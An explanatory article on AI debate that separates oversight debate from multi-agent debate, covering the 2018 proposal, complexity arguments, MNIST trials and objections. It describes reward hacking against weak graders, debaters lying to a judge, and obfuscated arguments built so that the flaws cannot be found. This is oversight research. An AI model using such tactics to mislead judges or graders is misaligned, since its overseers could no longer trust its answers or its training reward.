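# AI debate: from rewarding honesty to improving answer accuracy

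## Two uses of debate between AI systems

In AI debate, two or more AI systems exchange arguments about a question before a person or a program settles on an answer. The term covers two practices. In oversight debate, AI systems argue before a judge, usually a less capable one, to help the judge decide or reward correctly. In multi-agent debate, several language models read one another's answers and revise their own before the system gives a final answer. Researchers at OpenAI proposed oversight debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided. Multi-agent debate spread from 2023 as a way to get more accurate answers from existing models. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, calls the two purposes "related but distinct". Much of the confusion about whether debate works comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about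 the other.

### Models, prompts and rewards

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next in a very large body of writing. The model answers a question by continuing the text one piece at a time. The text a user gives it is called the prompt, which can include a question, instructions about tone or role, a long document, or answers from other models. Multi-agent debate requires little more than adding other models' answers to the prompt.

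Most models choose each next piece of text partly at random, which researchers call sampling, so the same prompt sent five times can produce five different answers. Researchers measure how often the answers are right with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, usually with an answer key. Two common benchmarks in work on debate are GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) uses both, and its main measure is the usual share of questions on which the final answer matches the key.

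A developer can change a model's behaviour by prompting or by training. Prompting changes only the text the model receives, so its effect ends with the conversation. Training changes the model's weights, so its effect lasts. In reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, the model produces many answers, a grader scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be an answer key, a person or another model. A prompt can instruct a model to win an argument, but rewarding it for each win over many thousands of arguments gives it an incentive to win.

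### The supervision problem

Training by reward can be no better than the scoring it relies on. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a human supervisor can do. On the easiest tasks, the supervisor can demonstrate the right behaviour, such as labelling a picture correctly, and the model can learn by imitation. On harder tasks, the supervisor cannot perform the behaviour but can recognise it, so human approval can still serve as the reward. The paper's example is a robot doing a backflip. Hardly anyone could work out the motor commands, but anyone can see whether the robot landed. On still harder tasks, the supervisor can neither perform nor judge the behaviour, because it is too hard to follow without help or because the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the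 examples of an agent working in computer security and an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots.

The difficulty at this last level is that when people cannot check whether an answer is right, they reward answers that look right. Training then makes such answers more common, whether or not they are correct. If convincing wrong answers are easier to produce than correct ones, training on approval will favour the wrong ones.

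Reward hacking means raising the measured reward by exploiting the grader's errors instead of doing the task better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives flattery, bragging and misleading the user as examples of behaviour that graders tend to overrate. As a baseline without debate, the Google DeepMind team trained a model on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker model's verdict as the only reward. They used the answer key only to measure accuracy. The reward kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. On a task with no answer key, the developers would have seen only the rising reward and could not have known when to stop training. The team's examples of such tasks include summaries of long documents, records of what a coding agent did, and open-ended research.

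The grader in that experiment was a model. Kenton and colleagues extend the result to human graders by analogy, arguing that a person supervising a system slightly more capable than people would make the same kind of errors, and that training would lead the system to exploit them. They also cite some direct evidence about people from Wen and colleagues, who found in 2025 that training on human feedback can encourage outputs that are convincing but factually flawed.

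Using a model as the grader saves labour, but the grader is still likely to be weaker than the system it grades. Irving and colleagues expected that people would lack the time to judge every case, so they suggested training a model to predict the human verdict. Kenton and colleagues think it natural for developers to let the previous generation of a model grade the next.

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for the supervisor to check unaided. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, given around the end of 2023, Sam Bowman called the term "somewhat vague". He used it to mean finding a method for getting reliable answers from language models to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. For example, doctors facing a new disease might ask a model to propose molecules worth testing as drugs. The model might combine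 more of the literature than any person could, but a tentative answer of unknown quality would be of little use to the doctors. Bowman would therefore accept a method that left many questions unresolved, as long as the answers it did give were right.

### Two opponents before a judge

Oversight debate tries to make the supervisor's job easier by setting a second AI system against the first. In the 2018 version, two systems receive the same question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. OpenAI compares this to expert witnesses arguing before a jury, whose members could not have done the analysis but may be able to tell which expert has the better argument. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, so that training a system to win teaches it to tell the truth.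 The debate is mainly for training, and Irving and colleagues note that afterward a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

The case for this rests on two ideas from game theory. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss, as when two friends bet ten pounds on a football match. Experiments often divide a fixed prize instead. Kenton and colleagues take eight separate votes from the judge model and give each debater its share of the votes, so a six-to-two verdict gives one debater 0.75 and the other 0.25. The payoffs always add up to 1, which makes the game constant-sum. Subtracting one half from each gives 0.25 and −0.25, which add up to zero. Because the same subtraction applies to every possible outcome, it doesn't change which move is best, so the incentives are the same as in a zero-sum game.

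An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in a country where everyone does it, because a driver who switches alone risks a collision. Driving on the right is an equilibrium elsewhere for the same reason. An equilibrium is stable once reached, but it may be neither the only one nor a good one. Irving and colleagues hope that both sides try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium of the debate game, which is a fairly strong condition because it allows no exceptions. A game has an honesty incentive if a debater does best by telling the truth. Whether debate has one depends on the game and its judge. Even if it does, whether training finds the honest strategy also depends on the training method.

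### A panel revising towards one answer

Multi-agent debate uses models that are already trained and doesn't change their weights. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) popularized a version in which several copies of one model first answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the others' answers in its prompt, with a request to update its own. After a few rounds the copies usually agree, and their shared answer is the output. No judge picks a winner, and no copy is rewarded when another is wrong. The debate produces only an answer, so it has to be run again for every question.

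A panel that still disagrees after the last round can choose an answer by majority vote, as Wynn and colleagues do in their experiments. Majority vote also works without discussion. For example, five people at a restaurant can each add up the bill alone and accept the total that most of them got. This tends to work because arithmetic slips produce many different wrong totals, while the correct total repeats. It fails when people share a mistake, such as all reading a smudged price as an 8. When all the answers are sampled from one language model, researchers call the method self-consistency. It takes less computation than a debate with the same number of initial answers because the model doesn't have to process other answers, which makes it the obvious baseline for a panel.

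### How one word came to cover both

The two lines of work ran side by side for several years:

- In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems to debate before a human judge.
- In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried short debates on reading-comprehension questions, with people as both debaters and judges.
- In 2023, Du and colleagues used exchanges between models to improve answers to maths and factual questions, and Liang and colleagues did something similar for translation.
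- Also in 2023, Chan and colleagues had models debate the quality of a text in order to grade it.
- Late in 2023 came a longer study with human debaters, for which, as Julian Michael, in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, recalls, his team hired half of New York University's debate team.
- In 2024, Khan and colleagues, and separately an earlier team led by Kenton, tested debates between AI systems before judges who knew less or could do less than the debaters.
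- The same year, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on arguments between copies of a model.
- In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated debate training by sampling many arguments and favouring those that the judge scored highest, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning to play both the author of a solution and its critic.

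The two uses of debate have different origins. Du and colleagues name Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* as their inspiration. They cite the 2018 proposal as the most similar earlier work, but immediately point out that it has humans assess the debate. They aim to improve answers and do not claim to solve the supervision problem.

Because both practices are called "debate", evidence about one is still sometimes cited in support of the other. In their survey of earlier work, Wynn and colleagues separate debate for scalable oversight from the later exchanges between models, which they say some call "multi-agent deliberation". But their introduction lists the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, which tested whether debate helps a judge, among the successes of multi-agent debate, next to the paper by Du and colleagues. Qian uses "multi-agent debate" as the heading for both purposes before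 distinguishing them. A reader who sees only the claim that debate improves truthfulness cannot tell which practice the evidence supports.

The word "debate" also has several meanings within AI safety. Bowman warned his audience that others in the field who use it "might mean a bunch of things other than what we're doing". In his version, a human judge faces a question with two possible answers, and each debater has an assigned position, an answer it must defend whether or not it is true. The judge joins the conversation, asks for evidence, and can stay at 50–50 if neither side has made a complete case. Irving and colleagues had wanted debaters to choose their own answers, even the same one, so that the rules would not force anyone to lie. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues use another arrangement, in which one side writes a solution and the other criticises it without proposing a rival answer.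 These are all forms of oversight debate, since in each a judge decides and the debaters earn their reward by persuading that judge. They differ in how free a debater is to be honest, and a result from one may not hold for the others.

Multi-agent debate differs more from oversight debate. According to the 2018 argument, oversight debate should favour truth because an opponent gains by exposing a lie, a judge can recognise the exposure, and training turns those wins and losses into lasting behaviour. A panel of prompted models may reach better answers than one model alone, but it has no such rewards, so any gain in accuracy needs either its own explanation or a demonstration that some of these reasons still apply.

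## The 2018 argument that debate rewards honesty

The claim that oversight debate favours truth is a claim about one particular game. Irving and colleagues define it in five steps, and in their examples they call the two debaters Alice and Bob:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. They may state the same one.
3. The debaters take turns making statements, up to a fixed number.
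4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

The judge gets instructions in ordinary language, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." But the debaters' reward depends only on the verdict, so the argument holds only if telling this judge the truth wins more often than lying.

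### Why lying should lose

The argument rests on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical matter. It may hold for some kinds of questions and judges but not others.

Some made-up numbers show why, if the claim is true, a debater that wants to win should be honest. Suppose an honest debater beats a liar in 80% of debates, and two debaters of the same kind each win half the time. Against a liar, a debater wins 80% of the time by being honest and 50% by lying. Against an honest opponent, it wins 50% by being honest and 20% by lying. Honesty wins more often whatever the opponent does, so the only equilibrium is for both to be honest. Now suppose the rules stay the same but the judge is worse at recognising refutations, so that a liar beats an honest opponent in 60% of debates. Lying then wins more often whatever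 the opponent does, and training would tend to produce two liars.

If the central claim is true, Irving and colleagues also hope that training can find an honest equilibrium, at least approximately, and that the debaters at that equilibrium are about as strong as AI systems trained with no safety measures. If they were weaker, developers would have a reason to prefer the less safe method. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a narrower and more exact standard, under which a set of debate rules succeeds if every equilibrium leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly. This standard applies only to the answers, not to what the debaters are trying to do.

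Irving and colleagues propose reaching the equilibrium through self-play, in which one model plays both sides and learns from the results. At the start both sides make random statements, so a debater needs to be only slightly better than random to win. Its opponent then has to improve. Self-play had already produced very strong Go and chess programs, but the 2018 team knew of no theory that guaranteed the same for debate. In one possible failure they describe, both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because there are none left to expose. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier versions of the model sometimes prevents such cycles.

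Even successful training would not produce perfect play. The team hopes debaters near the equilibrium would miss some arguments but not deliberately mislead the judge, though they admit this hope is "far from a solid argument".

Refuting a lie also requires an opponent who can detect it. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may lie in ways that he cannot refute. Using one model with the same weights for both debaters should help. When Irving and colleagues discussed the paper with readers online, Christiano doubted that this was a large advantage, because a model may be better at arguing one side of a question than the other. Another participant worried that Alice, given time to prepare, could run a long calculation that Bob has not run and cannot repeat during the debate, and then lie about the result.

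### One line of argument out of many

The paper's main example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and the judge can't tell whether a better place exists. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice can't think of anything that would change the judge's mind again, she resigns and Bob wins.

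The debate ends when the losing side has nothing useful left to add, not when the judge feels sure. The judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first answer because they had forgotten about passports, and sure of Alaska a moment later because they didn't know about the expedited service.

Alice and Bob leave many points undiscussed. For example, Bali has nicer beaches, Alaska is pleasant in summer, and Hawaii is warm and doesn't require a passport for Americans. All the possible points and counterpoints form a tree, which branches wherever a debater could have said something else. If the debaters had ten plausible things to say at each of six turns, the tree would contain a million possible debates, and the judge would hear only one.

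One debate can show how the others would have gone because the debaters choose which arguments to make. Alice wants to win, so if she had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. Losing with her best objection is evidence that she would have lost with the others too. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a follow-up on the human side of debate, works through one of those other debates, which Alice also loses, perhaps more badly. She objects that Bali is too hot, and Bob replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. Alice says that Alaska is warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January.

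Irving and colleagues compare this with Go. Whether an opening move is good depends on an enormous number of possible continuations, so a novice can't judge it from the move alone. But the novice can watch two strong players finish the game and then count the score. The result is evidence about the opening move because both players were looking for the best continuation. It would be poor evidence if they were beginners, who often lose from winning positions. Similarly, debaters who are bad at predicting which arguments will win will overlook important ones, and their debate will reveal less about how other possible debates would have gone.

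This is also why Alice should lose if she responds to Bali by saying "Wait, no... Hawaii!", even if Hawaii is the best choice. The 2018 argument concerns debaters at the end of training, who should have found their best answer before the debate began, so Alice doesn't deserve the praise she would get for changing her mind in an ordinary discussion. Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska, and she has given up the answer she was supposed to defend. If she could keep moving to new destinations, Bob would have to refute each one, and the debate could grow very long.

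The rule gives Alice a strong reason to open with the best destination. If the judge can reliably tell which of any two destinations is better, Bob would beat any other opening by naming a better place. Two statements are therefore enough to find the best destination, however many there are.

Keeping debates short also requires a change from competitive debating, where a team loses marks if it leaves any of its opponents' arguments unanswered. In this game a debater can win by refuting a single argument, which keeps the discussion on one line of argument. This rule works better for proofs, where one false step invalidates the whole argument, than for conclusions that rest on many weak clues. For such conclusions, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. One reader,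 Wei Dai, objected that a debater with limited time will overstate some points by accident, however honest she is, and her opponent can search for those points. Christiano was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could deal with this problem.

Wei Dai also pointed out that the vacation debate doesn't realistically show strong play, since Alice wouldn't bring up passports if she could foresee Bob's reply. Irving agreed that the example was too simple. Skilled debaters would more likely both open with the best destination, which leaves little to argue about. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* predicts that such ties will be common if honesty wins, because a debater who disagrees with a true statement would lose. Irving thought that once both debaters have given the same true answer, the rest of the debate doesn't matter. He was more concerned about what happens close to that point, particularly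 whether debaters might be drawn to agree on a slightly wrong answer.

### What a limited judge can settle

To make the idea about trees precise, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program. Computer scientists sort problems by how much time or memory a program needs to solve them. A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Roughly, these are the programs that remain practical as questions get longer. The judge, which the paper calls H, is a polynomial-time program that outputs yes or no. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

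With no debaters, H answers the question alone and can solve the problems in the class P, which are those a program can solve in polynomial time. One example is checking whether a column of figures adds up to a stated total.

With one debater, the judge H can check a proposed answer. Suppose the question is whether 8,051 has a factor other than 1 and itself. Finding one takes some searching, but if Alice proposes 83, H only has to divide and get 97. NP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time program can check a "yes" answer in this way, given the right evidence. NP corresponds to training on human approval, as with the robot's backflip.

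With two debaters, the judge H can settle questions that no single piece of evidence would answer, such as whether there is a destination that no other destination beats. Alice can name the destination, but she can't easily prove that no other is better, because the judge would have to compare her choice with every place in the world. The judge doesn't need to do this, because Bob is trying to win by naming a better place. If he searches perfectly and can't name one, there isn't one.

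Each further turn allows a question with one more layer of "there is" and "for every". In the table, q is the question, x and y are statements by Alice and Bob, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| What the judge hears | Question it can settle | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | H(q) | P | Imitating human answers |
| One statement by Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reward from a human judge |
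| A statement and a reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Games with two turns |
| Many alternating statements | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | Games with a variable number of turns |

PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because a program can reuse its memory, the class includes problems that might take longer than the age of the universe to solve. One example is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves. A textbook theorem shows that any problem in PSPACE can be put in the alternating form in the last row, with a number of turns that is polynomial in the length of the question. Irving and colleagues conclude that for any such problem there is a polynomial-time judge with whom perfect debate gives the right answer. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE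 contains many problems outside NP. If they are right, a judge can settle far more problems by listening to two opponents than by listening to a single adviser.

### Counting primes by halving the dispute

The paper's example of such a debate is counting prime numbers. To take a small case, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are actually six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must split the range in half and state a count for each half. The two counts have to add up to seven, which the judge can check. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number.

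| Disputed range | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 for 15, 0 for 16 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice has ended up claiming that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, so Alice loses. She could have hidden the error elsewhere, but a false total always leaves at least one false half for Bob to challenge, because two correct halves would add up to a correct total.

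If Alice says six, Bob has no winning reply. If he challenges 9–16, then 13–16, then 13–14, then 13, the judge will find that 13 is prime, as Alice said. So her best opening is the true count. The judge reaches the right verdict by doing a few additions and checking one number, without having to count the primes.

The saving grows quickly with the size of the problem. Sixteen numbers take four halvings, a million take about twenty, and the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰ of them) take a hundred. For that last range, the fastest direct method the paper cites would need on the order of 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a million billion.

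Irving and colleagues apply the same method to a long simulation. Alice states the result at the end and at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this until the dispute is about one step, which the judge can check. This works only if each step has a single correct outcome. If the simulation involves chance, Alice can choose the chance events so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely.

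"AI safety via debate" calls all this an analogy, and there are several reasons to treat it as no more than that. The theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. It also lets us choose a judge to suit the problem, but we can't choose people's abilities. Counting is also an unusually tidy task because the parts combine by addition, and the paper acknowledges that it's unclear how well the method works when someone has to weigh different kinds of evidence.

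The assumption that the debaters have unlimited computing power may matter most. Bob needs to know which half is wrong, and the assumption guarantees that he does. A real opponent might be able to tell that a total is wrong without being able to find the false half. This is the root of the problem that researchers later called obfuscated arguments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) partly removes the assumption, with rules under which the debater arguing for the correct answer expects the larger payoff even with limited computing time.

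The analogy supports the more modest claim that a supervisor's limits need not, in principle, limit what debate can settle. In the idealized game, that limit depends on how capable the debaters are and how well developers can train them.

### A test with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak for real debates, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, with bright strokes on a black background. They first trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few bright pixels chosen at random. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four, compared with about 10% for guessing.

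In the debate, both players see the whole image and the judge sees none of it. The researchers assign one player to be honest and the other to lie. Each names a digit, and they take turns revealing one bright pixel to the judge. Neither can fake a pixel, but the liar can choose pixels that give a false impression. After six pixels, or four in the harder version, the judge decides which of the two digits fits better. In their announcement, Irving and colleagues give the example of a 5 that the liar calls a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which would suit a 6, and the honest player reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no bright pixels.

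The researchers also ran a version in which the liar did not have to commit to a digit. The judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong one.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar doesn't commit | Debate, liar commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Commitment made a large difference. A liar who hasn't committed to a digit can steer the judge towards a 3 or an 8, depending on how the honest player responds. Even with commitment, the honest player had to beat the best available lie, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded. So commitment doesn't seem to have helped only by leaving the judge with two digits to compare.

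The figures in the table average over who goes first, but the order mattered a lot with four pixels and no commitment. In that setting, the honest player won 68.4% of the time when it moved second but only 51.0% when it moved first, barely better than the judge did with random pixels. With commitment, the two figures were much closer, at 86.7% and 83.8%.

The 2018 team's intuition is that honesty has an advantage because an image is likely to contain more pixels that point convincingly to the true digit than to a false one. The liar still won on 11.1% of images when the debaters revealed six pixels, often by passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. This may be partly because the rules didn't allow debaters to reveal dark pixels. The best way to show that a digit is not an 8 would be to reveal a dark spot where an 8 has a stroke.

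The experiment is fairly good evidence that an honest player can beat a dishonest one before a judge who sees very little. It is no evidence that training leads to honesty, because the researchers assigned the roles and did not train the players. The players chose each move using Monte Carlo tree search, which meant trying out 10,000 possible continuations of the game and consulting the judge on the result of each. A trained debater would not normally have that kind of access to its judge. The players also used no language, so they could mislead the judge only by their choice of pixels, not by false statements or bad arguments.

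Beating random pixels also doesn't show that the opponent was responsible for the improvement, since one player choosing pixels unopposed might have helped the judge as much. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a later version of the experiment that also tests a single unopposed player, an arrangement called consultancy. The judge sees 4 of the 36 square patches that make up an image. The players choose their own answers, and the main measure is how often the first player's answer is correct.

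When the judge was trained only on random patches, as in 2018, its accuracy on the MNIST digits was about 95% with debate and about 90% with the unopposed adviser. Averaging the judge's opinions over every possible set of four patches, with no players, gave 93.5%. Across six sets of images, debate never beat this average by more than 2.9 percentage points. The post's interpretation is that the opponent mostly stops the first player from finding rare combinations of patches that fool the judge. When the judge instead trained on the patches that players chose, and could see their answers, no form of debate did meaningfully better than the unopposed adviser.

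This makes the 2018 result weaker evidence for the theory. According to the complexity argument, an opponent lets a judge settle questions it could not settle with one adviser, but the gain on MNIST seems to have a simpler explanation. That doesn't count heavily against debate in general. Averaging would work much less well for questions about a book, because random lines would rarely contain the answer, whereas random patches of a digit are quite informative.

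### Early trials with people

The team tested debates in language only through informal trials with people. In one game, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and describe it to a judge who can't see it. Each may draw rectangles for the judge and reveal one true pixel. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains a cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to keep lying to defend each lie, until he and Alice disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it.

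When Alice states the colour of a pixel in this game, Bob can win by revealing that one pixel if he knows she is lying. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge can take her statement as true.

The honest player usually won, but *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns against drawing strong conclusions from this. People find it hard to invent consistent details quickly, so a judge could catch a human liar by asking both players to describe the image for fifteen seconds. An AI system might have no difficulty inventing such details.

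The follow-up paper also describes a debate about theoretical computer science in which a lay judge picked the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. Results like this suggest that a debate can fail for ordinary reasons even when the honest side has the better case. In a second debate, the organizers let the judge ask questions.

Much therefore depends on the judge. The follow-up paper, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposes that debate may amplify whatever ability the judge already has. Debaters would do best by helping a judge who can follow an argument and give up a bias once someone points it out, but by exploiting the weaknesses of a less able one. If this is right, debate works above some threshold of ability and makes matters worse below it. The paper presents this as an intuition, and nobody knew whether people were above the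 threshold.

### Six premises

The six premises below are reconstructed from the claims, examples and warnings in the 2018 paper, because Irving and colleagues do not list them in one place. A developer can write two of them, opposed payoffs and commitment, into the rules of a debate. The other four depend on the training, the debaters, the judge and the question, so a developer has to check whether they hold.

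1. Opposed payoffs. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. The paper warns that rewarding both for apparent honesty could lead them to agree on the same lie.
2. Training to near equilibrium. The payoffs shape the debaters through training, which continues until neither could gain much by changing strategy alone.
3. Lies that are easier to refute than to sustain. This has to hold for the kind of question under debate and for the judge who decides it.
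4. Debaters of matched strength. Each can find the flaws in what the other says, including flaws that the judge would miss.
5. A judge able to settle the last narrow point. The debate ends in something that the judge can decide correctly, on evidence that neither side can fake. If two debaters disagree about a coin flip and the judge can never see the coin, no amount of debate will help.
6. Commitment to a stated answer. Each debater gives an answer before the argument starts and loses by abandoning it, so an opponent has to defeat only one position.

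## Objections to the honesty argument and the proofs that answer some of them

Several early objections concern the judge. Irving and colleagues asked what would happen if Alice opened with a false statement that the judge already believed. Bob may need to rely on facts that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't, and a debate that follows a single line of argument gives him little room to establish them. Psychologists call this belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by how well it fits one's existing beliefs rather than by whether its conclusion follows.

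The proposed practical remedies are to take a majority vote of several judges, give more weight to people who show less bias in tests, train judges, or avoid questions that people judge badly. Irving and colleagues cite one study in which people's cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted their belief bias, but the studies they cite have mixed results on whether time pressure matters. A majority vote would do little to correct a bias that most judges share.

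A judge may also be unable to follow the debate. Suppose Alice says that the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is a lemma on page 1,729, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. The judge knows none of the vocabulary, so the debaters continue until they disagree only about whether one short statement follows from a few others. A judge might be able to check that step without understanding the terms. For example, anyone can see that if every monoid is a semigroup and an object is a monoid, then the object is a semigroup. Alice can't keep moving to new statements, because she has said where the first mistake is.

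Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy. A debater might slip in a step that looks logical but isn't, and nobody knew how well people could check statements full of unfamiliar words. They would accept a debate that ends with a debater admitting the question is too hard, but a successful lie "could be disastrous". They therefore want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend that admission against the opponent. If judges reward this too generously, debaters will claim ignorance about everything.

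Random processes are a further problem because they defeat the halving method. If Alice simulates 100 fair coin tosses and reports heads every time, Bob can't point to any single toss as an error. Fixing the random numbers in advance would solve this in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubted that realistic debaters could learn to play the resulting game. Bob could also present a second, equally plausible simulation with a different result, but a liar could use the same tactic against a fair simulation, and Irving and colleagues left the problem open.

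### A perfect judge with too little time

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which debate can fail even if the judge reasons perfectly. Both debaters know the true state of the world, choose their answers at the same time, and then argue. A debate is truth-promoting if the winning answer is always exactly right when both sides play optimally.

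They analyse a simple model called feature debate, based on the 2018 game with handwritten digits. The world is a list of facts, each a number between 0 and 1, and the debaters answer a question about a quantity that depends on some of them. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one fact. The model leaves out lies about these facts, because an opponent could expose them and the judge could check. The judge knows how likely each possible world was at the start, updates correctly on the 2N revealed facts, and estimates the quantity. A debater scores better the closer its own answer is to that estimate and the further away its opponent's is.

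If the answer depends on at most N facts, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With fewer rounds than relevant facts, it may not be. Suppose someone tosses three fair coins, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd (1 for yes, 0 for no). In two rounds, each debater can reveal two facts, including any of many irrelevant ones. Seeing two coins doesn't help the judge, because the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even.

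To win with the true answer, a debater would have to show the judge all three coins, but can reveal only two. The opponent can answer "one half", spend both turns on irrelevant facts, and win, because the judge's estimate stays at one half. Both debaters therefore do best by answering "one half", which is wrong whatever the coins show.

The failure depends partly on the rule that debaters can only reveal facts. If the honest debater could state what all three coins showed and challenge the opponent to deny one of the results, the judge would need to check only that coin. The prime-counting debate works this way, but it also requires an opponent who knows which part of a false claim to deny.

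### Errors that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates with human debaters and judges in which the honest side often lacked that knowledge. They had already found and fixed several other problems, such as a dishonest debater saying something ambiguous and deciding later what it had meant. For AI debaters, they proposed cross-examination, which saves a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued, and show the judge any contradictions.

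They had no fix for obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments made of many plausible steps, in which even a strong honest opponent cannot find the flaw. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has been able to find. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. For instance, if 8,051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by it would leave a remainder of 1, but the remainder is different. Bob uses such a test to argue, correctly, that RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself.

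Alice says the number has no factors. To adapt the example slightly, suppose she divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false. Bob knows from his test that at least one is false, but if he could reliably tell which range to challenge, and then which part of that range, he could factor the number. If he chooses at random, he will almost certainly challenge a true claim.

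Alice can make the same complaint about the mathematical proof that Bob's test relies on, saying that one of its steps must be wrong but she doesn't know which. The judge now has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that it contains an error but can't find it. Any step the judge checks in Bob's argument will be correct, and so will almost any step in Alice's. High confidence in each step is not enough to show that a whole argument is correct. If a judge is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 independent steps, there is only about a 37% chance that all of them are right.

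Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. Bob might persuade the judge that an error in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so Alice's failure to find one is stronger evidence that the proof is sound. They were more worried about the physics questions in their experiments, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. They believed they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, and they saw no easy way to tell these from honest arguments. Two honest arguments, written out less than halfway, already had around 30 steps each, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side.

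A debater can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. She picks a supporting claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. She then supports that claim in the same way, and repeats this many times. By the end, she is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to defend her answer easily.

This is a serious objection to the claim that lies are easier to refute than to sustain. Giving both debaters the same ability doesn't help, because neither can find the flaw. The problem is most likely when a model knows an answer from patterns in many examples, as an experienced doctor might recognise a disease, but any argument a layperson could check relies on very different reasoning. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate with realistic debaters can essentially be trusted only for conclusions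 that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. Their evidence comes from arguments and debates produced by people, so it doesn't show how often trained models would discover the same strategy.

### Writing out the whole argument

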